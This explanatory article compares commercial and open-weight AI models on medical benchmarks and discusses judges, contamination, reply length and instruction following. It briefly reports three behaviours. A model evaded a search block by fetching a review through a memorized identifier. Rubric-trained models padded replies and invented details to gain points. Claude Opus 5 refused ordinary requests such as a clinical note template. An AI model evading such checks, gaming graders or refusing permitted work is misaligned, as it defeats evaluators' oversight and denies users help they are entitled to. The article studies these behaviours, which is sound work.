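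Yan and colleagues tested 38 models. GPT-5.2 scored highest with 39.2%, followed by GPT-5.1 with 38.5%. The highest open-weight scores they reported were 25.6% for Baichuan M3, a Chinese medical model, 25.0% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and 22.5% for GLM-4.5. GPT-5.2 therefore led the best open-weight model by 13.6 points. Most of that gap is specific to OpenAI's commercial models, since the best commercial model from any other company, Grok 4.1, scored 28.3%. All three open-weight models beat Gemini 3 Pro (18.3%) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (17.0%).

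The judge, GPT-4.1, is an OpenAI model, so self-preference could account for some of that lead, but probably not most of it. GPT-4.1 scored its own answers at only 13.8% and GPT-4o's at 5.1%, lower than those of Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The grading is also imprecise. On a sample of 50 cases, the correlation between GPT-4.1's scores and those of two physicians was 0.54, where 1 would be perfect.

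The low scores partly reflect omissions rather than wrong advice. GPT-5.2 failed 50% of the completeness criteria and 38% of the accuracy criteria, while gpt-oss-120b failed 55% and 45%. The two models' failure rates differ by 6 to 8 points on each of the five aspects that the rubrics cover, about half the gap in their overall scores.

Yan and colleagues next scored each model on only the cases posted after its cutoff, or after its release if the maker had not disclosed one. Of the 38 models, 32 scored lower than on the full set. The largest fall was 3.99%, for the open-weight Kimi K2, and scores for every version of GLM, another open-weight family, fell markedly. For six models they also published scores on cases from January 2026 alone, with and without retrieved medical literature, shown below as percentages.

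| Model | Type | All cases | January 2026 | January 2026, with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | commercial | 39.2 | 36.8 | 37.2 |
| Grok 4.1 | commercial | 28.3 | 24.2 | 27.4 |
| Baichuan M3 | open-weight | 25.6 | 24.5 | 25.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | open-weight | 25.0 | 23.2 | 24.2 |
| GLM-4.5 | open-weight | 22.5 | 16.2 | 20.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | open-weight | 15.5 | 8.7 | 15.5 |

The two commercial models lost 3.2 points on average and the four open-weight models lost 4.0, a small difference. The gap between GPT-5.2 and the best open-weight model shrank slightly, from 13.6 points to 12.3. Baichuan M3 came out in January 2026, so its training data could conceivably include some of these cases. But gpt-oss-120b has a training cutoff of June 2024, and its gap to GPT-5.2 also stayed about the same. Contamination therefore does not seem to hide a larger gap between the best commercial and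 open-weight models.

Among individual open-weight models, GLM-4.5 lost more than a quarter of its score on the fresh cases, and Qwen3-14B lost almost half. The gap between GLM-4.5 and gpt-oss-120b was under 3 points on the full set but 7 points on the fresh cases.

These falls may reflect missing knowledge as well as memorized answers. Retrieval recovered all of Qwen3-14B's loss and most of GLM-4.5's, but added almost nothing for GPT-5.2. Yan and colleagues did not report how much retrieval helps on the older cases, so it may help weaker models on old and new cases alike. The comparison is also rough, because the full set contains many cases from after the models' cutoffs, which makes any drop look smaller. And if the cases are spread evenly over the three years, January 2026 contributed only about 75 of them, few enough for chance to move a score by several points.

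GPT-4.1 also classified the causes of the 100 worst answers from each of the six models. The most common cause was neglect of the patient's details, such as other illnesses or reasons to avoid a drug, which accounted for 35% of GPT-5.2's failures and 45% of gpt-oss-120b's. Missing or outdated knowledge accounted for only 8% and 11%. Misread questions and ignored instructions caused none of GPT-5.2's failures and only 8% of gpt-oss-120b's. These percentages are shares of 100 bad answers per model, so they don't measure how much each cause adds to the gap.

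### SciConBench

*Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (Jung, Diniz and colleagues, 2026) introduces SciConBench, a benchmark based on Cochrane reviews, which weigh all the available studies on a medical question. The model gets the question and must write a paragraph stating the conclusion. Other models split that paragraph into single facts and compare them with the review. Precision measures the share of the model's facts that the review supports, with a penalty for contradictions, and recall measures the share of the reviewers' conclusions that the model covered. The final score, F1, combines the two on a scale from 0 to 1, on which the reviewers' own text scores 0.95.

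For the main test, Jung and colleagues used 268 reviews published after January 2025, the latest training cutoff among the commercial models they first compared. Without web access, GPT-5.1 scored 0.332 and the best open-weight model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored 0.316. This gap of 0.016 is too small for the test to reliably detect, since its limit is about 0.037 with that many questions.

However, the two models were not compared on equal terms. The makers of the open-weight models have not published training cutoffs, and DeepSeek V4 Pro came out in mid-2026, after all 268 reviews had appeared. Jung and colleagues acknowledge that its training data may include some of the answers. DeepSeek V4 Pro is also more than half a year newer than GPT-5.1, so the two belong to different generations even if there was no contamination.

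Models with web access can also look up the published answers. The open-weight GLM-5.2 rose from 0.298 to 0.469 when it could search freely, but fell back to 0.320 when the researchers blocked Cochrane's pages and anything published after the review in question. Most of the gain had come from finding the published conclusion. OpenAI's o3-deep-research, a commercial research agent, fell from 0.508 to 0.337 under the same restriction, barely ahead of DeepSeek V4 Pro at 0.326.

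DeepSeek V4 Pro once got around the block by using an identifier it had memorized to request a review from a public database. The researchers closed that loophole. The incident shows that the model's training data contained at least a reference to the review, though not necessarily its conclusions.

In September 2026, Jung and colleagues tested newer models on 185 reviews published since July 2025, with the same block in place. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.411, and the best open-weight model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, scored 0.324. The gap of 0.087 is about twice the smallest difference that 185 questions can reliably detect. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, both open-weight, scored 0.323 and 0.321, slightly above Claude Opus 5.5 at 0.312 and Gemini 3.8 Flash at 0.299. As in LiveMedBench, the whole gap comes from OpenAI's lead, and an OpenAI model, GPT-5.4 mini, graded the answers.

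## HealthBench: graded answers in health conversations

A diagnostic case gives the model a full history, but people who ask a chatbot about their health usually leave something out. A good reply may need to ask for the missing information or tell them to go to hospital immediately. OpenAI released HealthBench in May 2025 to test such replies. It contains 5,000 invented conversations and 48,562 grading criteria, about ten per conversation, written by 262 physicians from 60 countries. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the conversations span 26 specialties and 49 languages, and many have several turns.

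Each criterion belongs to one of five axes: accuracy, completeness, communication quality, context awareness and instruction following. OpenAI also published two smaller sets. HealthBench Hard contains 1,000 especially difficult conversations, and HealthBench Consensus keeps only criteria that at least two physicians validated. (HealthBench Professional, for clinicians' work, is a separate and later benchmark.)

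### Scoring a reply

The judge, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, reads the conversation, the model's reply and a single criterion, and decides whether the reply meets that criterion. It repeats this for every criterion in the rubric. The score for the reply is

S = Σ pᵢmᵢ / P

where pᵢ is the number of points for criterion i, mᵢ is 1 if the reply meets it and 0 if not, and P is the sum of the positive points alone. Negative criteria describe faults, so a reply that "meets" one loses points.

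*Baichuan-M2* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reprints a question from HealthBench Hard. An obstetrics resident has a patient with gestational diabetes, 32 weeks pregnant, whose fasting glucose is about 105 mg/dl on 16 units of long-acting insulin. The guideline threshold for intensifying treatment is 95 mg/dl, and the resident asks whether to raise the dose to 20 units. The rubric below is invented to show the scoring arithmetic on two possible replies.

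| Criterion | Points | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says that glucose is above target and the dose should rise | +8 | met | met |
| Recommends a small increase and an early recheck | +6 | met | not met |
| Warns about low blood sugar | +5 | met | not met |
| Mentions monitoring of the fetus | +4 | not met | not met |
| Gives a direct answer about 20 units | +3 | not met | met |
| Endorses a higher dose without any safety advice | −7 | not met | met |

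The positive points add up to 26. Reply A earns 8 + 6 + 5 = 19, or 73%. Reply B earns 8 + 3 − 7 = 4, or 15%. Both replies would probably count as correct on a multiple-choice exam, because both raise the dose. Reply B follows the resident's instruction better, but that criterion is worth few points.

A single reply can score below zero, and even an empty reply can, because some negative criteria describe omissions. A model's overall score is its mean score across all conversations, or zero if that mean is negative. GPT-4o's score of 0.0 on HealthBench Hard may therefore come from a negative mean.

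### Published scores

The table lists the main published results as percentages, in order of release. OpenAI's figures come from its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) and its results for GPT-5. Most of the Baichuan figures come from *Baichuan-M3* (Dou, Yang and colleagues, 2026). The Kimi and DeepSeek figures come from a copy of Moonshot's model card at FriendliAI, a model-hosting company.

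| Model | Type | Released | HealthBench | Hard | Source of score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | commercial | 2024 | 32.0 | 0.0 | OpenAI |
| o3 | commercial | April 2025 | 59.8 | 31.6 | OpenAI |
| gpt-oss-120b | open-weight | August 2025 | 57.6 | 30.0 | OpenAI, high reasoning effort |
| gpt-oss-20b | open-weight | August 2025 | 42.5 | 10.8 | OpenAI, high reasoning effort |
| GPT-5, with reasoning | commercial | August 2025 | 67.2 | 46.2 | OpenAI |
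| Baichuan-M2 | open-weight | 2025 | 60.1 | 34.7 | Baichuan |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, early version | open-weight | 2025 | 46.9 | – | Moonshot's table |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | open-weight | November 2025 | 58.0 | – | Moonshot, 4-bit weights |
| GPT-5.2 | commercial | December 2025 | 63.3 | 42.0 | Baichuan, high reasoning effort |
| Baichuan-M3 | open-weight | January 2026 | 65.1 | 44.4 | Baichuan |

Only rows from the same tester are safe to compare closely. OpenAI, Baichuan and Moonshot each ran their own models, and a different judge or reasoning setting can shift a score by several points. According to its launch notes on the Kimi website, Moonshot tested K2 Thinking at temperature 1.0, which allows some randomness in the wording. It took many of the scores for rival models from published sources. Its table predates the December release of DeepSeek-V3.2, so the DeepSeek score must belong to an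 earlier version.

Raising reasoning effort from low to high increased gpt-oss-120b's score from 53.0% to 57.6% overall and from 22.8% to 30.0% on Hard. The smaller gpt-oss-20b gained only 2.1 points overall, and on Hard it did better at medium effort (12.9%) than at high. Longer reasoning didn't make up for the smaller model's size, since gpt-oss-120b at low effort still beat gpt-oss-20b at high effort by more than 10 points. One likely reason is that the smaller model stores less medical knowledge, though larger models tend to be better at other things too.

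o3's overall lead of 2.2 points over gpt-oss-120b is probably real, but its 1.6-point lead on Hard could be chance. A later study of 610 HealthBench conversations found 95% confidence intervals of about 2 points either way. If scores vary as much across the whole benchmark, the intervals would be about 0.7 points either way on all 5,000 conversations and 1.5 points on the 1,000 in Hard. The difference between two models would then be uncertain by about 1 point overall and 2 points on Hard.

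### How far GPT-5 reopened the gap

OpenAI released gpt-oss on 5 August 2025. It scored almost as high on HealthBench as o3, the company's strongest earlier model on the test. GPT-5 followed on 7 August, as Becker's Hospital Review reported in *OpenAI releases new model with health focus*. In two days, the gap between OpenAI's best commercial model and gpt-oss-120b grew from 2.2 points to 9.6 on HealthBench and from 1.6 points to 16.2 on HealthBench Hard.

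These figures are for GPT-5 with reasoning. The smaller GPT-5 mini, also with reasoning, scored 64.1% overall and 40.3% on Hard, still well ahead of gpt-oss-120b. The version of GPT-5 that answers without extended reasoning scored only 54.3% and 25.5%, below gpt-oss-120b at high effort. So in August 2025, whether the commercial or the open-weight model gave a person the better answer could depend on which version of GPT-5 they used.

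Other open-weight models soon narrowed the gap with GPT-5. Baichuan-M2 has 32 billion weights, about a quarter as many as gpt-oss-120b, but trailed GPT-5 by only 7.1 points overall and 11.5 on Hard. In November, Moonshot's table showed Kimi K2 Thinking 9.2 points behind GPT-5 overall but almost 14 points ahead of the commercial Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored 44.2%. As on LiveMedBench, OpenAI's lead over open-weight models did not extend to commercial models generally.

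In Baichuan's own tests in early 2026, Baichuan-M3 scored 1.8 points higher than GPT-5.2 overall and 2.4 points higher on Hard, but about 2 points below the scores OpenAI had published for the older GPT-5. Either GPT-5.2 was worse than GPT-5 on this benchmark, or Baichuan's test was stricter than OpenAI's. If the test was stricter, M3 may have caught up with GPT-5 too. Either way, the catch-up took about five months, slightly longer than most estimates of the general lag.

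The models' scores are closer together on the Consensus set. GPT-4o scored 88.7%, gpt-oss-120b about 90%, o3 92.8% and GPT-5 95.7%. OpenAI's older o3-mini scored 91.1%, slightly higher than gpt-oss-120b, although it was 20 points behind on the full benchmark. Much of the spread on the full benchmark therefore comes from criteria outside this agreed set. GPT-5 still has an advantage on the Consensus set, where gpt-oss-120b lost more than twice as many points.

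OpenAI also reported that GPT-5 made one-eighth as many factual errors as o3 on difficult conversations, and that its failures in potentially urgent situations fell by a similar factor. OpenAI did not give matching figures for gpt-oss, so the comparison shows how quickly commercial models improved but doesn't measure the open-weight gap in safety. That gap could matter more than the gap in average scores. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), a literature survey, reports that worst-case performance on HealthBench was about a third lower than average performance, and that models were still unreliable in some situations, including emergencies.

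### Twenty models under the same conditions

The best check on the makers' own figures is *HealthBench-Psych* (Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), from a team at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The team selected the HealthBench conversations about mental health. Claude Opus 4.8 screened all 5,000 conversations, and three clinicians reviewed the candidates together with a hidden sample of rejected ones. The clinicians wanted to include 6% of those rejects, so the team searched the remaining ones again. The final set has 610 conversations, of which 119 also belong to HealthBench Hard.

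The team then gave the conversations to 20 models without added instructions and saved one reply from each model per conversation. Three judge models (GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) graded the same replies. These are some of the average scores, as percentages.

| Model | Type | Mental health, 610 conversations | Hard, 119 conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | open-weight | 62.7 | 40.8 |
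| GPT-5.5 | commercial | 62.4 | 40.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | commercial | 62.0 | 41.5 |
| Grok 4.5 | commercial | 61.2 | 37.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | commercial | 61.0 | 40.8 |
| Claude Fable 5 | commercial | 59.1 | 35.1 |
| Kimi K3 | open-weight | 56.8 | 31.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | open-weight | 55.4 | 31.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | open-weight | 44.6 | 17.7 |

The top five models are statistically tied, so the gap here is essentially zero, but that depends on Kimi K2.6. Without it, the best open-weight model is Kimi K3, 5.6 points behind GPT-5.5. K3 is newer than K2.6 and does better on general benchmarks, but it scored 5.9 points lower here, too large a drop to attribute to chance. Claude Fable 5 also scored lower than Opus 5, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored slightly lower than GPT-5.5. The latest version of an open-weight model may therefore not be the best one for conversations like these.

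Refusals lowered Claude Opus 5's score by about a point. It returned nothing in 10 of the 610 conversations, including one in which a psychiatrist asked for a clinical note template. Neither Kimi model refused anything. Without those ten conversations, Claude would score 63.1%, just above Kimi K2.6, with the difference still within the margin of error.

Mental health makes up only about an eighth of HealthBench, but models score similarly on this subset and on the full benchmark. With the original judge, GPT-4.1 scored 48.3% on the subset, against a published 48% on the full set, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 49.9% against 52%. The tie at the top therefore plausibly extends to the full benchmark. The November 2026 audit of clinicians' questions also found that HealthBench separates models poorly.

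### OpenAI's role and the judge

OpenAI sells some of the models in these comparisons, and it also recruited the physicians, published the rubrics and chose one of its own models as the judge. A company could unintentionally build its own idea of a good answer into such a test. If OpenAI trains its models to hedge or ask questions in the way the rubrics reward, they will score well for reasons mostly unrelated to the quality of their medical advice.

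The published evidence is somewhat reassuring. OpenAI released the conversations, criteria and grading code, so others can rerun the test. Flathers and colleagues did so with GPT-4.1 on all of HealthBench Hard and got 15.7%, against OpenAI's published 16%. OpenAI's GPT-4o did badly on the benchmark, and in the mental-health study every judge, including OpenAI's, gave Kimi K2.6 the highest score. OpenAI's competitors Anthropic and Meta also report HealthBench results for their models, so they evidently find the test useful.

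A shared house style may still be part of the reason gpt-oss-120b scored so close to o3. OpenAI trained gpt-oss with methods similar to those it used for o3, and notes that the resulting models have a personality similar to that of the models in ChatGPT. In Moonshot's table, the September 2025 version of Kimi K2 scores 43.8%, about 14 points below gpt-oss-120b, and the early version of DeepSeek-V3.2 scores about 11 points below gpt-oss-120b. The near-tie of August 2025 was between two OpenAI models, so it is weaker evidence about open-weight models from other companies.

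The choice of judge affects a model's score much more than its ranking. In the mental-health study, Gemini 2.5 Flash graded 7.7 points above the average judgement, while GPT-4.1 graded 3.2 points below it and Claude Haiku 4.5 graded 4.5 points below it. A developer could therefore raise its model's score by about 11 points, more than the gap between gpt-oss-120b and GPT-5, by replacing GPT-4.1 with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge. But the three judges ranked the 20 models in almost the same order, with rank correlations of 0.93 to 0.95, where 1 means identical order.

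The mental-health study found no clear sign that judges favoured their own replies after correcting for each judge's severity. However, Pombal and colleagues had found shifts of up to 10 points on HealthBench, so the question isn't settled. The mental-health study used three fairly weak judges in a single specialty, and its results may not hold for a newer judge grading the best model in its own family.

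Negative criteria, which deduct points for faults, are another source of error. *Baichuan-M2* reports that the judge in the team's similar grading system often marked these criteria by whether the reply was good instead of whether the fault was present. A good reply then loses points for a fault it avoided. The team fixed the problem by writing separate instructions for positive and negative criteria. HealthBench uses one set of instructions for both, but these explain the distinction and include worked examples.

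### Longer replies

A longer reply has more chances to meet positive criteria. In the insulin example, Reply A could gain 4 points by adding a sentence about monitoring the fetus, which the resident had not asked about. This would raise its score from 73% to 88%. An extra sentence lowers the score only if it triggers a negative criterion, and a rubric may have no criterion against excess length.

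Models can learn to exploit rubrics. The Baichuan team found that its models tended to "cover everything" when trained with them, so it added a bonus for short replies. The bonus is 4 divided by the square root of the reply's length in tokens. A reply of 400 tokens would get 0.2 and one of 1,600 tokens would get 0.1, on top of a rubric score between 0 and 1. Only replies that already score well are eligible, so a short but wrong reply doesn't earn the bonus. Replies became shorter while scores on a sample of HealthBench continued to rise, which suggests that, at least for that model, some of the length had been padding that earned no points.

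OpenAI now adjusts for length as well. The *HealthBench* page on LLM Reference, a site that collects benchmark results, lists scores from OpenAI's June 2026 documentation for GPT-5.6. The leading GPT-5.6 model scored 55.6% raw and 57.0% after adjusting for length, with replies averaging 1,764 characters, or somewhat under 300 words. On HealthBench Hard, the site lists GPT-5.6 Sol at 31.1% raw and 33.1% adjusted.

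GPT-5.6 Sol's raw score on HealthBench Hard is about the same as o3's and 15 points below GPT-5's. OpenAI's medical answers seem unlikely to have fallen back to the level of early 2025. Shorter replies probably explain part of the drop, and OpenAI may also have changed other settings. But adjusting for length restores only 2 points, so length as OpenAI measures it accounts for little of the difference.

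Reply length complicates any claim that the gap has closed. If commercial developers shorten their models' replies and open-weight developers don't, raw scores will converge even if the gap in medical content stays the same. The mental-health study used raw scores, so Kimi K2.6's tie with the best commercial models may be partly due to reply length. Comparing length-adjusted scores for the same saved replies would be an easy way to check.

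### Training on similar rubrics

Baichuan trained both M2 and M3 with rubrics that closely resemble HealthBench's. A language model checks each reply against separate criteria worth between −10 and 10 points, and training strengthens whatever behaviour raises the total. Baichuan used its own criteria, so this training is more like practising on a very similar exam than seeing the real one in advance. It can teach real skills, such as asking about allergies before suggesting a drug, but it can also teach the model what graders reward.

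The Baichuan team acknowledges this in *Baichuan-M3*, which describes how models trained with M2's method gained points through wordiness, stock cautions and invented details. To measure the invented details, the team split replies to HealthBench questions into single claims and had a search system check each one against medical sources. The system marked a claim as refuted when the sources contradicted it and as uncertain when the evidence was insufficient.

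| Model | HealthBench score | Claims refuted | Claims uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 63.3 | 2.37% | 2.78% |
| Baichuan-M2 | 60.1 | 5.73% | 5.43% |
| Baichuan-M3 without factual training | 66.2 | 4.68% | 3.64% |
| Baichuan-M3 | 65.1 | 2.45% | 2.07% |

HealthBench scores made the open-weight M2 look closer to GPT-5.2 than it was in factual accuracy. M2 scored only 3.2 points lower, but sources refuted more than twice as large a share of its claims. The highest-scoring version of M3 also had nearly twice as large a share of refuted claims as the released version. Physicians write the rubrics in advance and can't foresee every false statement a model might add, so a reply can earn nearly all its points and still contain errors that no criterion covers.

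The released M3 did much better. Its share of refuted claims was about the same as GPT-5.2's, though its HealthBench score fell by 1.1 points. The team also used probes, which estimate from a model's internal activity whether it represents a statement as true. In about 45% of M3's refuted claims, the false statement agreed with the model's internal knowledge, meaning that this knowledge was wrong. Many of the others did not fully match the model's apparent knowledge. Missing or mistaken medical knowledge is therefore only part of the problem, and training a model to make claims that match its internal knowledge can remove many errors without adding medical knowledge.

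M2's results also suggest which skills rubric training improves. The team lists completeness, communication, context awareness and emergency referrals among the areas where M2 ranked first of the models it compared, but not accuracy or instruction following.

M3 led GPT-5.2 by 1.8 points on HealthBench but trailed it by 13.6 on LiveMedBench, a different rubric test by Yan and colleagues. Its lead over gpt-oss-120b shrank from 7.5 points to 0.6. LiveMedBench includes Chinese cases, which should have suited a Chinese medical model. Some change is expected because the two tests have different questions and their criteria were written differently. But a reversal this large suggests that training for HealthBench's style of test raised M3's score there considerably.

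## Medical knowledge and instruction following in small medical models

A model can get a medical question wrong because it lacks the medical knowledge or because it doesn't follow the instructions for answering. Fixing the first problem takes more medical training or a larger model, but a clearer prompt or a few worked examples may be enough to fix the second. The difference is clearest in small medical models, which are open-weight models of up to about 8 billion parameters with extra training on medical material, because many of them have both problems.

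### Splitting a score into two parts

On a multiple-choice test, a program can give credit only for an answer it can read. Therefore

measured accuracy = share of readable answers × accuracy among readable answers

If 22.8% of a model's answers contain no valid option and 45% of the rest are correct, its measured accuracy is 0.772 × 0.45 = 0.347, or about 35%. That is 10 points below its accuracy on the valid answers alone. Replacing each invalid answer with a random letter would raise the score to about 40%, since one guess in four is right.

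The 22.8% figure comes from Hariprasad (2026), *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency in Small Open-Source Language Models*. Hariprasad ran five small open-weight models on an ordinary computer, using 200 questions from each of three tests and five wordings of every question. Meditron-7B, the only medical model, is Meta's Llama 2 with further training on PubMed abstracts and clinical guidelines. Unlike the four general models, it has had no instruction tuning, which trains a model on example requests paired with suitable responses.

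The table shows MedQA results as percentages. Accuracy is the mean over the five wordings, and the last column is accuracy divided by the share of readable answers.

| Model | Weights | Instruction-tuned | Unreadable | Accuracy | Accuracy among readable answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 3 billion | yes | 0.8 | 45.7 | 46.1 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 3.8 billion | yes | 10.5 | 41.2 | 46.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 7 billion | yes | 4.7 | 42.9 | 45.0 |
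| Gemma 2 | 2 billion | yes | 2.1 | 37.0 | 37.8 |
| Meditron-7B | 7 billion | no | 22.8 | 23.7 | 30.7 |

Phi-3 Mini scored 4.5 points lower than Llama 3.2, almost entirely because of unreadable answers. When the two models gave a valid option, they were equally accurate.

Even Meditron's readable answers were right only 31% of the time, not far above the 25% that guessing would give. Meditron trailed Mistral 7B, a model of the same size, by 19 points. Unreadable answers explain 6 to 8 of those points, depending on which of the two factors one changes first, and wrong answers that the program could read explain the rest.

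Hariprasad concludes that Meditron failed despite substantial medical knowledge, which he or she infers from the model's training material. The MedQA results don't show that knowledge, but they don't prove ignorance either, because the study capped replies at ten tokens, or seven or eight words, which left no room for reasoning. The program also took the first standalone A, B, C or D as the answer, so it would count a reply that began "A patient with" as option A.

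Changing the wording of the prompt affected accuracy a great deal, even though the medical content of the questions stayed the same. Meditron got 4.0% of the MedQA questions right with the original prompt and between 26.5% and 30.5% with the other four, so most of its unreadable answers probably came from that one prompt. Phi-3 Mini fell from 48.0% with a bare question to 26.5% with an instruction to act as a physician sitting the exam.

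Meditron scored 2.0% on PubMedQA, and 99.0% of its answers contained no "yes", "no" or "maybe". Each PubMedQA question comes with the abstract that holds the evidence, so a model needs little medical knowledge to answer it. Llama 3.2, which has less than half as many weights and no medical specialization, scored 65.0%. Only about ten of Meditron's 1,000 answers were readable, which is too few to measure its medical knowledge.

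A multiple-choice score well below the level of guessing suggests that a model is not answering in the required format. In *ClinFusion*, Yuan, Qian and colleagues (2026) found that Google's MedGemma 1.5 4B scored 2.25% on the multiple-choice test SuperGPQA. In their own benchmark of medical instructions, only 27.4% of its responses had the required format. They inspected its answers by hand and concluded that its scores on several tests were artificially low.

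### With and without instruction tuning

Meditron differs from the other four models in its age, its base model and its medical training, so Hariprasad's study can't isolate the effect of instruction tuning. Tanwar, Nathani and colleagues (2025) made a better-controlled comparison in *Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs* by comparing versions of the same model. A base model has only learned to continue text. The model's maker then produces an instruction-tuned version, and other developers produce medical versions.

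The team gave each version ten medical tests, mostly multiple choice. They prompted the model to put its reasoning between special markers, give its answer in a set format and then stop. The figures are percentages.

| Model | Version | Mean accuracy | Used the markers | Valid answer format | Stopped after answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | base | 69.5 | 0.0 | 94.7 | 1.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | instruction-tuned | 69.5 | 28.9 | 96.7 | 45.9 |
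| Llama 3 8B | medical (Aloe-Alpha) | 72.4 | 89.0 | 99.6 | 41.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | base | 75.2 | 1.7 | 99.1 | 10.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | instruction-tuned | 78.3 | 99.3 | 99.8 | 97.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | medical (Aloe-Beta) | 80.2 | 0.6 | 100.0 | 97.9 |
| Phi-3.5 | instruction-tuned | 78.9 | 62.0 | 98.4 | 64.1 |
| Phi-3.5 | medical (MediPhi) | 79.3 | 39.5 | 98.3 | 83.2 |

The two base models gave valid answers 95% and 99% of the time without any instruction tuning, probably because the prompt pointed them to worked examples and base models are good at continuing a pattern. Meditron had no examples to copy. A few examples in the prompt can therefore replace instruction tuning when only the form of the answer matters. Even with the examples, the base models rarely stopped generating text on their own.

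Instruction tuning also added little to accuracy once the answers were readable. It made no difference for Llama 3 and added 3 points for Qwen2.5.

### How medical training can erode instruction following

Fine-tuning changes the same weights that produce a model's existing behaviour. Training only on papers and hospital notes does not reward the model for keeping to a word limit or answering with one letter, so it can lose those abilities while getting better at predicting medical text. Researchers call this loss catastrophic forgetting.

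Yuan and colleagues found signs of weakened instruction following in Lingshu, a family of medical models that accept images as well as text. Lingshu followed the required format in 80.4% of responses at 7 billion weights and 82.6% at 32 billion, well below the general Qwen models it was built from. The loss is avoidable, since the team's own medical model, ClinFusion, also started from general Qwen models and scored 98.1% and 98.9% at similar sizes, compared with 96.0% for GPT-5.2. The team designed both ClinFusion and the benchmark, which may have inflated ClinFusion's scores but doesn't explain Lingshu's drop.

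Worked examples can repair some of the damage. In *Empowering Healthcare Practitioners with Language Models*, Corbeil, Ben Abacha and colleagues (2025) gave models transcripts of 100 consultations and had them list every order for a drug, laboratory test, scan or follow-up visit as structured data. They scored each model on how well it found the right orders, penalizing both missed and invented ones.

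| Model | Type | No examples | One example | Two examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | commercial | 68.2 | 67.9 | – |
| o3-mini | commercial | 66.5 | 69.2 | – |
| Phi-3.5 | open-weight, general | 56.0 | 64.5 | 62.2 |
| MediPhi | open-weight, medical | 42.2 | 61.0 | 66.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | open-weight, general | 61.8 | 56.9 | 62.8 |
| Med42 8B | open-weight, medical | 55.1 | 65.2 | 63.2 |

Both medical models did worse than their general counterparts without examples, but slightly better with two. With two examples, MediPhi came within 2 points of GPT-4o's one-example score. The gap between the best commercial and best open-weight model shrank from 6.4 points without examples to 4.0 points with one.

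The program could not read 10% to 20% of the outputs that the open-weight models produced without examples, compared with 1% to 4% of those produced with examples. This difference can explain at most about half of MediPhi's 24-point gain. The examples also showed the models what counts as an order and how to word it. None of this is medical knowledge in the usual sense, so MediPhi's score without examples was a poor measure of its medical knowledge.

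Tanwar and colleagues were more favourable, concluding that medical fine-tuning generally helps. Each of their three medical models had a mean accuracy 0.5 to 3 points higher than its instruction-tuned counterpart. Those averages are fragile because, judging by the scores, six of the ten tests had only 11 to 31 questions each. On MedQA, the medical version scored higher than the instruction-tuned version in the Qwen family (66.6% against 63.0%) but lower in the Llama (60.6% against 65.8%) and Phi (59.2% against 62.0%) families. Most of the Llama family's average gain came from a test of classifying relationships described in paper abstracts, where accuracy rose from 72.4% to 91.0%.

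Their results also show that a model can ignore an instruction without losing points, as long as the scoring program doesn't depend on that instruction. Aloe-Beta put its reasoning between the markers in only 0.6% of answers, compared with 99.3% for Qwen's own instruction-tuned version, but all of Aloe-Beta's answers had a valid format.

Aloe-Beta's developers started from the base model, so it never had Qwen's instruction tuning to lose, and "forgetting" may be the wrong word for it. MediPhi did start from an instruction-tuned model, with mixed results. It used the markers less often than that model (39.5% against 62.0%) but more often stopped after answering (83.2% against 64.1%).

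### Merging the weights of two models

A developer can combine the weights of a medically trained model and an instruction-following model without further training. Lyu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Countering Catastrophic Forgetting of Large Language Models for Better Instruction Following*, did this with two versions of Llama 3.1 8B. One was GatorTronLlama, which they made by training the base model further on PubMed literature, clinical guidelines and hospital notes. The other was Meta's instruction-tuned version, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

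GatorTronLlama scored 22.4% on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a general model, scored 52.5%. Despite all its training on medical text, GatorTronLlama led by only half a point on a set of medical tests, 69.0% to 68.5%. Like Aloe-Beta, GatorTronLlama was built from a base model, so its low IFEval score reflects training it never received at least as much as any ability it lost.

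The simplest merge takes a weighted average of each pair of corresponding weights:

merged weight = (1 − t) × medical weight + t × instruction-tuned weight

If a weight is 0.20 in the medical model and 0.50 in the instruction-tuned one, a merge with t = 0.7 gives 0.3 × 0.20 + 0.7 × 0.50 = 0.41. The team also tried spherical interpolation, which follows an arc between the two sets of weights instead of a straight line and so better preserves their overall magnitude. Both methods need models with the same structure. A shared base model probably helps too, because weights in the same position are then more likely to have similar functions.

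The spherical merge with t = 0.7 scored 51.7% on IFEval, nearly matching the instruction-tuned model, and 69.7% on the medical tests, slightly above both parents. With t = 0.4, the medical score reached 70.4%. The team tried nine ratios with each method and picked the best using the same tests, so luck may explain some of the 1.4-point medical gain over GatorTronLlama, though it can't explain the 29-point rise on IFEval.

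Merging is also faster. Producing nine merged models took 40 minutes on one graphics processor, while instruction tuning on 409,593 medical examples took more than 18 hours. The merged model also learned new tasks from fewer examples. After training on 64 radiology reports, it scored as high on summarizing such reports as GatorTronLlama did after training on 256. The score measures a summary's similarity to a reference text, not whether the summary is medically correct.

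### Training against a rubric

Answering a multiple-choice question with a valid letter is a much narrower skill than handling the conversations in HealthBench Hard. In *InfiMed-ORBIT*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested five medical models with 7 or 8 billion weights on that benchmark, and all five scored 0.

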